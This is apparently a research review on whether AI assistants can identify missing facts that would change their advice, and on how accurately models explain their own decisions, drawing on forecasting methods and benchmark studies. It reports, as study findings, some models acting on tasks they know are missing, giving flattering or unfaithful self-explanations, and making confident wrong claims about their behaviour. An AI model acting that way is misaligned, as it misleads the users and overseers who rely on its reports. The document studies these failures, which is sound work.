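FRI scores a question by how far each possible answer would shift the forecast, weighted by how likely that answer is. The size of a shift from an old forecast *p* to a new one *q* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D(q, p) = q log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

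Expected shift = P(yes) × D(forecast if yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast if no, forecast now)

Score = expected shift / current uncertainty

The current uncertainty, in bits, comes from the same formula for yes-or-no facts as in the earlier blood thinner example. A score of 100% means the answer would remove all of that uncertainty.

In FRI's example, a forecaster called Eve puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030, but such an attack wouldn't change her forecast, so the question scores zero. The other two rows use invented numbers.

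| Event | Chance that it happens | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 15% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Moderate warning sign | 15% | 10% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| Dramatic warning sign | 0.1% | 90% | 2.9% | 2.1% |

For the moderate sign, the expected shift is 0.15 × 0.0764 + 0.85 × 0.0044 = 0.0152 bits. Dividing that by Eve's current uncertainty of 0.194 bits gives the score of 7.8%. The dramatic sign would change her forecast far more, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is worth less.

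The score that FRI calls "value of information" measures information gain as a share of the most that anyone could learn. It doesn't include choices or utilities, so a question could score well without changing what a government should do, just as asking about tablets or capsules scored well without changing the advice.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answers would change their forecasts. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The best question from the interviews scored 6.3%, and the best from the platforms scored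 0.28%.

The comparison somewhat favoured the interviews, because the platform questions were not written to help predict human extinction. The superforecasters also spent no more than a minute on each question. Most importantly, the scores depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether those predictions are right. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking them as the questions start to resolve in 2030.

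### Different people need different facts

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, used the same approach with 22 participants who disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that were due to be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts.

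The best questions for each group were largely different. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, FRI's summary, the concerned group mostly chose questions about alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. Lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm by AI were the main topics for the sceptics, who generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but expected to change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous capabilities.

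Each list describes what would change that group's forecasts, which may not be what should change them. Like a disclosure that is faithful but wrong, a forecaster's list could accurately report what would change the forecast even if the list rests on a mistaken theory.

### What people leave out when they ask for advice

People asking for advice also have to report their own priorities. Cash and Oppenheimer imagine a car buyer who tells the salesman that off-road driving is the top priority, when fuel economy matters more to them. The salesman does nothing wrong, given what he heard, but the buyer goes home with a Jeep and a $100 weekly fuel bill.

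The way an adviser asks can change the answer. The psychologist Tversky noted that people's stated preferences differ systematically between methods of asking that should be equivalent. For example, people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but demand a higher price to sell the second bet. An assistant that asks "What matters most to you?" may therefore recommend a different car than it would if it offered two cars and asked which the user prefers. Where it can, an assistant might ask both ways and mention any conflict between the answers.

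People can report facts about themselves more easily than they can explain their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about their own history, sensations and plans, even if they can't observe how they reach a judgement. A user can answer "Which tablets do you take?" and check the packet, but to answer "Is anything about your health relevant?" they have to work out what affects the advice, which is the assistant's job. Users can't answer some questions at all, such as one about a recent kidney test whose result they never saw. The assistant can then say where to find the answer or give advice that is safe whatever the answer is.

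Some facts go unmentioned because they seem too small to matter. Storms and Nisbett interviewed people with insomnia in 1970 and found that they blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked an overheated room, irregular hours, or exercise and smoking just before bed. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people expect a large effect to have a large cause. Someone who asks an assistant for help with sleeping might describe a difficult job at length without mentioning that their bedroom is too hot.

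This is consistent with the finding by Kempermann and colleagues that users and professionals largely agreed on the facts worth mentioning, because those users were ranking facts from a profile that someone else had written. Recognising an important fact on a list is easier than thinking of it, so an assistant would do better to name the overheated room than to ask whether there is anything else it should know.

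Klein and O'Brien (2018) report in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* that people use far less information than they expect to before forming an opinion, whether of political candidates or new foods. A user who asks for every consideration may decide after reading only a few.

### Which methods would work on AI models

Policy capturing suits models better than people. Early studies often needed more than 100 judgements from each person, which Cash and Oppenheimer say probably caused fatigue and pushed people towards shortcuts. A model doesn't get tired, and a tester can send it thousands of versions of a request, each in a fresh conversation with no memory of earlier answers. The tester then doesn't have to fit a formula, because the re-asking test can show directly whether a fact, or a combination of facts, changes the advice. A model can answer the same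 request differently each time, so the tester would need several answers to each version.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers would work too. A tester could ask a second model, or a pharmacist, to predict which facts would change the first model's advice. If those predictions are as accurate as the first model's disclosures, the disclosures may come from general knowledge of the subject. They would still help the user but wouldn't be evidence that the model has special knowledge of itself.

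FRI's scoring is also easier to check with a model. FRI's forecasters predicted how they would respond to events years away, whereas a model can predict how a fact would change its advice and the tester can supply that fact a minute later.

It is less clear whether a model should list its assumptions before recommending anything. A model builds on the text it has already written, so a recommendation at the start could influence the reasons that follow, much as an early number can anchor an expert's estimate. That is a reason to try both orders, but studies of human anchoring can't show which works better for models.

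Other parts of these methods depend on human memory or motives. FRI promised $1,000 for the most valuable questions and advised interviewers to leave silences for the expert to fill. Neither has an obvious equivalent for a model. People may deny an influence because it embarrasses them, as witnesses to an emergency might when asked whether the presence of others stopped them from helping. Their explanations are likely to grow more stereotyped as their memory of a decision fades, so researchers ask promptly. Asking a model promptly makes no difference if the conversation is still in its context window. In a new conversation, the model has no record of the decision unless it is given that text or has a memory feature.

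## Can models pick out the missing facts that matter?

Current models usually notice that a problem lacks information, but they often ask about the wrong things or stop asking too soon. Researchers have found this with planning problems and logic puzzles, where a program can calculate which missing facts matter.

The test closest to giving advice is Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks in *From Questions to Decisions*. Four recent models were only slightly more likely to uncover facts that would change the best plan than similar facts that would not.

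### Planning around facts that one person knows

In each task, a model makes a plan for someone, such as a set of delivery routes or a staff rota. It gets the organisation's records and a short request from an operator, and it can run a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem. The records are incomplete or out of date, and the operator knows a few facts that they lack, for example that a truck broke down this morning or that a carer's certificate has lapsed.

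The model can question the operator, who may send up to 15 messages, and then submits an initial plan. The model is told in advance that this plan is the one that counts. If the operator rejects it, the model may revise it twice.

The operator answers only questions about particular things, such as a named vehicle. A general question like "Any other constraints?" gets no information, because otherwise one question could reveal every hidden fact. This makes the tasks harder than many real conversations, where a dispatcher who was asked "Is anything different today?" would probably mention the broken truck.

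A checking program gives each plan a loss from 0 to 1. A plan that breaks a constraint is infeasible, meaning nobody could carry it out, and has a loss of 1. For any other plan, where the aim is to keep cost down:

Loss = (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan) / cost of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1

A route 10% longer than the shortest possible one therefore has a loss of 0.1.

### How much a missing fact can cost

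The solver also measures how much each hidden fact matters. It compares two versions of the problem, one in which the fact holds and one in which the records are right:

Regret of fact *h* = minₓ max{loss of plan *x* without *h*, loss of plan *x* with *h*}

For each plan *x*, the formula takes the larger of its two losses. It then finds the plan for which that loss is smallest, which is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know whether the fact holds. Statisticians call that plan's larger loss the minimax regret. It is zero if one plan is best in both versions.

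One task is to plan door-to-door rides with two vehicles over the shortest total distance. The records allow vehicle 1 to return as late as 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. A plan that keeps it out until 11:00 would fail. A plan that brings it back by 10:00 would work with either deadline, but it would be 35.3% longer than necessary if the deadline were 11:40. The safest plan can therefore lose 0.353, which is the fact's regret.

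That figure applies when the model has only the records. When it also has all the other hidden facts, the regret of the 10:00 deadline falls to 0.007, probably because those facts already force a longer plan that brings vehicle 1 back early. The regret of another hidden fact, a 25-minute limit on each ride, rises instead. It is 0 when the model has only the records, because the shortest plan already meets the limit. Once the other facts rule out that plan, the limit makes the best remaining plan 14.1% longer.

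A model therefore can't rank all the missing facts at the start and work down the list. It has to reconsider the ranking after each answer because, for example, learning whether a patient has one medical condition can change how much it matters whether they have another.

A fact can also make the best possible result worse without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup still had the price listed in the records, but the best blend is the same at either price, so this fact's regret is 0 once the other facts are known. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

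Unlike the expected value of information, regret ignores how likely a fact is. With the utilities from the ibuprofen example, paracetamol is the safest choice for someone who may or may not take a blood thinner. At worst it is 4 utility points worse than ibuprofen, so the regret is 4 whether 3% of people take a blood thinner or 0.1%. The value of information is 2.88 at 3% and 0.10 at 0.1%. Regret works for a test in which nobody knows the probabilities, but an assistant that used it to choose its caveats might name many remote possibilities.

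### Facts that only look important

A model could uncover many plan-changing facts by asking about everything. To detect this, Ask2Decide includes 95 "twins", which have the same form as plan-changing facts but don't change the best plan. In the rides task, vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds as important as vehicle 1's deadline, but the same plan is best with or without it. A model that reasons about its plan should uncover more of the plan-changing facts than of the twins.

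The table shows the results for all 43 tasks. The last two columns count facts that the operator revealed before the initial plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Initial plans infeasible | Average loss | Average loss if given every fact | Plan-changing facts uncovered | Twins uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
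| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the loss came from facts they hadn't uncovered. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing. The other three uncovered plan-changing facts 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins, a small difference given that each rate could be off by about 10 points.

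On 17 larger tasks, with many flights, ships or clients, even that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but uncovered 37% of the plan-changing facts and 39% of the twins. Its average loss was 0.88, compared with 0.07 when it had every fact, so it could solve these problems but didn't uncover the facts it needed. It could have used the solver to choose its questions, by changing one vehicle's deadline at a time and asking about that vehicle if the best plan changed. *From Questions to Decisions* suggests building a questioner guided by regret, but doesn't test one.

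The comparison with twins is a little unfair to the models. In most tasks, the researchers calculated a fact's regret from its actual value, which a model can't know before it asks. Vehicle 2's actual deadline of 10:40 doesn't change the plan, but a deadline of 9:30 might. If 9:30 was plausible, the deadline was a decisive fact and asking about it was sensible. The similar rates therefore don't prove that the models asked at random. Stronger evidence of a problem is that even the best model failed to uncover almost half of the plan-changing facts.

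Feedback hid much of this weakness. After up to two revisions, average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.45 for the three models that regularly asked questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 because a rejection signaled that something was wrong.

### How people answer

These results come from a simulated operator modelled on real people. The researchers first had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. The participants weren't experts, so they received the hidden facts as notes, and an app showed them whether each plan would work.

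In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, participants rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A default simulated user, a language model with the same notes and a simple prompt, left that fact out of only 7% of its replies. Its replies averaged 35 characters, compared with 24 for people.

The more forthcoming simulated user made recovering from infeasible initial plans look slightly easier. With people, 32.9% of initial plans and 7.6% of final plans were infeasible, compared with 48.5% and 6.1% with the default simulated user. The small difference in final plans could be due to chance.

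The researchers then adjusted the simulated operator to match people's habits, and it held back the correcting fact 48% of the time. On 24 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash submitted an infeasible initial plan 16 times with this version and 14 times with the default one, so the main result doesn't depend on which simulated operator is used. Real operators might differ from both, since they have to remember the facts and may volunteer some of them.

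Simulated users can also give wrong answers. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that carry out everyday tasks with software tools, cites an earlier benchmark that found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with one simulated user. The rate was 16% in a new set of tasks that restricted what the simulated user could do. The simulated user in *MultiVerse* answers questions from a short list of hidden facts and declines anything else.

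### When exactly one fact is missing

QuestBench (Li et al., 2025) tests the simplest case, in which each problem lacks one fact and the model picks a question to ask from a list. A typical logic problem gives a few facts about an imaginary person and rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The model has to pick the question whose answer would settle whether Alice is, for example, pleasant.

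The best models of the time chose the right question in over 90% of school maths problems. The highest score in logic problems was 50%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and the highest in planning problems about stacking blocks was 47%, from an experimental version of Gemini 2.0. The right question could be found from the rules, since a simple program that searched up to ten steps through them scored 99.8% in logic and 93.9% in planning.

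A model that can solve a problem when given all the facts may still fail to identify a missing one. Huang and colleagues, who built a harder set of tests on QuestBench, found that Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered every logic problem that included all the necessary facts. When one fact was missing and the model was asked to name it, it succeeded only 47% of the time.

Recognising that a problem is incomplete is also a different skill from identifying the missing fact. In another version of QuestBench, models could answer "not sure" instead of solving a problem. Those that recognised incomplete problems more reliably were only slightly better at picking the missing fact, with correlations of 0.09 in logic, 0.11 in planning and 0.26 to 0.29 in maths. An assistant that often says "it depends" may therefore be no better than others at naming the missing fact.

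### When several facts are missing

Real requests often lack more than one important fact. Huang and colleagues' MT-InfoSeek tests cover logic, maths, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and the game of 20 questions. In most of them, the model asks for one fact at a time and decides when it has enough information to answer.

The tests are based on the minimal sufficient set, the smallest group of facts that would settle the answer whatever those facts turned out to be. In the guessing game with the shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle, the set contains three facts: whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. No two of these facts would identify the animal in every case.

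A lucky player may need fewer answers. Huang and colleagues say the penguin takes all three, but a "yes" to feathers would identify it at once. The turtle does need all three, because each answer excludes one of the other animals.

Models almost always recognised that a logic problem was incomplete, but they underestimated how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of problems that lacked one fact, 50% of those that lacked two and 25.5% of those that lacked three. When two facts were missing, the models' guesses were too low more than four times as often as too high.

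Telling a model how many facts were missing helped little. When three facts were missing, GPT-5 named exactly the right three 17.5% of the time without being told the number and 16.5% of the time when told.

GPT-5 did much better when it could keep asking questions. The table shows how often two models gathered enough information to determine the answer. In the gene tasks, the models had to work out which stable pattern of activity a network of genes would reach.

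| Facts missing | GPT-5, logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | GPT-5, genes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92.3% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 61.0% | 88.7% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 38.0% | 80.2% | 88.3% |
| 4 | not tested | not tested | 62.8% | 90.6% |

Neither model was better in both subjects, so success in one is weak evidence of success in another. In logic, GPT-5 partly made up for imprecise choices by asking more questions. When one fact was missing and it could choose only once, it picked the right fact 58.5% of the time. When it could keep asking, it always found the right fact, after 2.1 questions on average.

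On logic problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to stop asking questions too early. With three facts missing, it asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 4.7 for GPT-5. It had enough information only 38% of the time but still answered correctly 69.8% of the time. Yes-or-no answers are easy to guess, so scoring only the answers would have hidden that it stopped too early.

Huang and colleagues also tried rejecting any answer a model gave before asking three questions. Qwen3-30B then had enough information in 53.2% of cases, up from 27.5%. Results for GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which seldom stopped early, hardly changed. Qwen3-30B could evidently find more of the facts than it usually did, but the rejection was also a hint that a real user might not give.

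### Does the order of questions matter?

In medicine, one answer often determines what to ask next. Whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic, for example, affects which examination a doctor should do. Huang and colleagues turned diagnostic pathways from textbooks and guidelines into tasks and compared models that followed each pathway's order with models that didn't.

When three facts were missing, GPT-5-mini's diagnosis was right in 82% of the cases where its questions covered all three in order, and in 62% of the cases where they covered all three out of order. The order may not have caused the difference, since a model that has learned the pathway is more likely both to follow it and to choose the right diagnosis.

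Another test supports that explanation. The researchers gave the models 59 diagnostic pathways to consult, including the right one. With these, GPT-5-mini was 98% accurate when it asked its questions in order and 93% accurate when it didn't, though the second figure comes from only 15 cases.

The pathways also helped it decide what to ask. It asked for all three missing facts in 70% of cases, up from about a third, and its overall accuracy rose from 56% to 88%. Real guidelines would probably help less, because these pathways used the same wording as the tasks. Still, much of the difficulty seems to have been a lack of medical knowledge, which a developer can supply.

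### Results for stronger models

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer among the strongest models, and those in QuestBench are older still. *NFTBench* (2026) tested 15 newer models on tasks involving NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership. Some tasks were possible as stated, some were impossible, and 13 required the agent to ask for clarification. On the ten synthetic tasks among those 13, ten of the 15 models succeeded at most 30% of the time, but 12 models solved over 70% of the synthetic tasks that needed no clarification.

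The best models did much better. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 of the 13 clarification tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on six. Both succeeded on 194 of the 213 tasks overall, so an ordinary success rate would not have shown the difference. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest overall score, which gave equal weight to the three kinds of task. It was also the best of the four models in Ask2Decide, but over half of its initial plans there were infeasible. Recognising that a task needs clarification seems to be easier than finding several hidden facts in a large problem.

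How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. *AM-Bench* found that rates of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. It estimated that answering agents' questions would raise their success by about 15 percentage points when their goal was unclear or incomplete, but would do little to stop them from breaking constraints nobody had told them about. Hidden limits like vehicle 1's deadline may therefore be especially hard to uncover.

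*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced task descriptions with a meaningless placeholder and let agents either act or ask what the task was. In some responses, the agent acknowledged that the task was missing and then acted anyway.

### From puzzles to advice

These test scores don't show how often an assistant would name the right facts when giving advice. Puzzles are harder in one way, because the model may have to search through dozens of rules to find that a fact matters, whereas an assistant can simply recall that blood thinners matter for ibuprofen. The improvement with diagnostic pathways suggests that advice based on well-documented rules could be easier than a logic puzzle.

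Advice is also harder than many puzzles, which list the facts a model may ask about and have a definite answer to every question. MT-InfoSeek treats all questions as equally easy to answer, although asking someone's age takes a moment and a blood test may take days.

A missing-context disclosure also differs from a series of questions because the assistant writes it all at once. GPT-5 did well on the logic task when it could ask another question after each reply, but it was much worse at naming all the missing facts in advance. In the logic and gene tasks, models often gathered more of the necessary information when they spread the same number of questions over several turns. An assistant that asks good questions may therefore still write an incomplete disclosure.

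None of these tests gives credit for a disclosure. In the rides task, a model could submit the shortest plan and add, "This assumes that vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40. If it has to be back by 10:00, use this other plan." The operator could then pick the right plan without answering a question, but Ask2Decide would score only the first plan and count it as infeasible.

Testers could use twins to test advice, even without a solver. For the ibuprofen request, they could pair "takes warfarin" with "has already taken paracetamol today". Both concern another medicine, but only warfarin should change the advice. A pharmacist could prepare many such pairs, and testers could count how often an assistant names each fact. The pharmacist would have to consider every plausible value of each fact, such as every amount of paracetamol the person might have taken, to avoid the problem with vehicle 2's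 deadline.

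## Do models know what would change their own advice?

Language models can often identify facts that affect their answers, but they are poor at saying how much a fact would have to change to alter an answer. They also tend to treat incomplete information as enough. Most of the evidence comes from questions that included the relevant facts, and only a few studies have tested models on questions where those facts were missing.

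An assistant that reliably follows medical rules can predict its own advice from those rules, without special knowledge of itself. Self-knowledge matters when the assistant would break those rules, for example by recommending ibuprofen to someone who takes warfarin.

### Asking for a change that alters the answer

Researchers often test this with counterfactual explanations. A model answers a question, then rewrites the question in a way meant to change its answer. The tester then submits the rewritten question in a new conversation, as in the re-asking test.

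*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, whom a model judges to be at high risk of heart disease. The model might say that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. This explanation is valid if the model does predict low risk when retested at 110. It is minimal if no smaller change would have had the same effect. If the prediction actually changes at 128, the explanation is valid but not minimal, and a doctor who read it might wrongly expect the model to call the man high-risk at 120.

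To measure minimality, the researchers had to know exactly where each model's answers changed. They built three small datasets containing every possible combination of two to four facts. One combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary Americans, and the models had to say whether each earned more than $50,000. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. Once a model had answered for every row, the researchers could look up the nearest row with a different answer and see how far the model's suggestion overshot it:

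Distance = average, over all the facts, of (change in the fact / range of the fact)

Excess distance = distance to the model's suggestion − distance to the nearest row that changes the answer

For example, the houses had one to five bedrooms, so one extra bedroom is a quarter of that range. Averaging this over four facts gives a distance of 0.0625.

When the researchers asked only for a change, the seven models, which are all old now, usually changed more than they needed to. The edits by OpenAI's o3 always altered its answer, but their average excess distance was 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to change a house's details so that it would be worth over $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

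The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would alter their answers. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%, because the changes the models proposed tended to be too small. Across all three datasets, the models found the exact smallest change 15% of the time, up from 3%.

Either mistake in a disclosure could mislead the user. Suppose an assistant recommends investing an inheritance but would recommend paying off any debt with an interest rate above 8%. If it writes that its advice would change "above 25%", someone paying 15% will wrongly conclude that they should invest. If it writes "above 5%", someone paying 6% will wrongly expect it to recommend paying off the debt. Yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone takes warfarin, have no threshold to misjudge, so these results apply mainly to ages, doses and amounts of money.

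The models may have failed because they weren't trying to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning, a version of DeepSeek-R1 never explicitly tried to, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. But instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers don't explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed explanations failed every time. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, since o3 picked the nearest of four rows in all 1,000 trials.

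Larger models do better on an easier version of the task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten old Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews so that the models' own verdicts on them would reverse. The models also edited short passages to change whether a given statement followed from them. With the simplest prompt, the smallest Llama model reversed its verdict on 3% of the film reviews and the largest on 82%. Across both tasks, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

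Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its explanations. The difference may come from the task. It is easy to guess that replacing "dull" with "engaging" will make a review more positive, so a model can succeed by knowing about reviews without knowing anything about itself. It is also impossible to list every possible review, so Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how much of the text an edit preserved but not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

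They also asked the models to list the words behind an answer before making an edit. In 15 of 20 settings, this prompt produced the edits that best matched the words human annotators had marked as evidence. But it raised the success rate over the simplest prompt in only 11 settings and lowered it in the other nine, which included every test of the three largest Qwen models. An explanation can therefore look more reasonable to people without being more accurate about the model.

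### Predicting a model from its explanation

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't say exactly where the answer changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which Mayne co-led, measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. Researchers call this simulatability. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

Gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

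If an observer predicts 80% of answers correctly without explanations and 85% with them, the explanations have removed a quarter of the observer's mistakes, so the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%.

The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In each of 7,000 tests, the similar question differed from the original in at most two facts. Five language models acted as observers.

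Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. The average gain was highest for diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). No explanation could have reached 100%, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached 78%, compared with 36% with its explanations.

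Depending on the model, between 6% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue into the women.

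Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked older models yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Seeing a model's explanation helped both people and judge models predict its answers to altered questions. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge model and about 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without explanations and so had less to gain.

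### Explaining unexpected behaviour

Models may explain their answers to standard questions better than they explain their odd mistakes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, mostly from prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out an unexpected behaviour. The investigator then ran 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behaviour recurred.

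In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function could produce. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The original names had suggested a range that didn't match the code.

Another case resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and in its written reasoning it gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses.

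Karvonen and colleagues then trained two Qwen models on the results of such experiments. In one form of training, the model saw its own response and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. The trained models got better at this for new behaviours and for conversations from a different source. They also got better at a task the training hadn't covered, predicting whether their verdict on someone's conduct would change if the user hadn't given an opinion first.

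Before training, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answered yes to every case in that task. Afterwards it answered yes to 82% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, never answered yes before training, and afterwards did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

The other form of training taught the models to write an explanation of their behaviour and edits that would test it. Five observer models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read these explanations and predicted what various edits would do. The explanations hadn't helped the observers before training, but afterwards they helped the weakest observers and made the strongest less accurate.

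The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A weak observer has trouble finding the cause in a long conversation, so even an unreliable suggestion can help. A strong observer predicts fairly well from the conversation alone, and a wrong claim can lead it to abandon a correct prediction. The training examples may have encouraged these confident claims, because they were reports full of measured results, such as how often a mistake occurred before and after an edit, but a model writing a new report hasn't run any experiments. Training a model to write precise disclosures could likewise teach it to sound as though it had checked them.

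### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

Some researchers think models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information about their own workings that an observer can't get from their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models. The replacement always came from a model that had given the same answer to the original question.

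| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped more than another model's, but another model's explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of the difference could come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering, which the other model never saw. The Gemma models don't write out such reasoning, so it can't explain their difference, which was the smallest of any family.

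The remaining advantage doesn't prove that a model can observe its own workings. A model that has learned to treat cholesterol as important may use it in a prediction and mention it in an explanation, because both draw on the same learned association. Nisbett and Wilson said much the same about psychologists and stockbrokers. This hardly matters to a user, since the explanation is helpful either way.

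Karvonen and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour no better than another model with the same training did. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical sets of about 24,000 experiments, all about one of the two models. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They note that an earlier study of the same pair did find an advantage for the model itself on a narrower task, so the effect may be fragile or may need more training data.

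*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) also found little sign of privileged access in tests of 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers asked each model how often it would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering.

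Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may have information about the answer it is producing but not about its habits across many conversations. A disclosure falls between the two because it concerns how the model would answer the same request with one fact added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks in good conditions but isn't dependable.

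### Why the studies disagree

The two studies that Mayne worked on both included questions about income and heart disease, so their results probably differ more because of the measure than the subject, although the second study also used newer models. To name the smallest change, a model must know exactly where its answer switches. An explanation can score well on simulatability with much less detail. For example, "High cholesterol and chest pain both point to heart disease" gives no threshold, but it will help an observer predict the model's answer for the next patient.

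The task matters more in the comparison with Karvonen and colleagues, as they say. General knowledge is a good guide to how a model will use cholesterol to predict heart disease, but a poor guide to behaviour that researchers selected because it was unexpected. Advice about ibuprofen and warfarin is normally like the heart disease questions. If some detail of the wording leads the assistant to overlook the warfarin, however, the advice becomes more like the randomNum case, and a disclosure based on medical knowledge would be wrong about how the assistant behaves.

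Results also depend on who reads the explanation. Observers who can already predict the model well gain little from an explanation, and a wrong one can hurt their predictions more. A person asking about back pain probably has no idea how the assistant would respond to different facts, so they could learn a lot from an accurate disclosure but are unlikely to notice if it is wrong.

### Thinking of a fact that is absent

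In most of these studies, someone had already identified the facts that might matter. Mayne and colleagues gave the models a list of facts with the possible range of each, and Karvonen and colleagues supplied the edits in their yes-or-no task. An assistant writing a disclosure has to think of the missing fact itself, choose a value that would matter, and then predict its own advice.

Models have trouble judging whether something affected their answer, even when it is in the prompt. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 leading models whether their answer relied on a user's suggestion, then checked by removing the suggestion. Nine of the models acknowledged its influence in at most 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it would have given the same answer anyway.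 Its overall score was still the best, at 0.66 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. Training on examples where influence had been measured raised the scores of four smaller open models to between 0.85 and 0.90.

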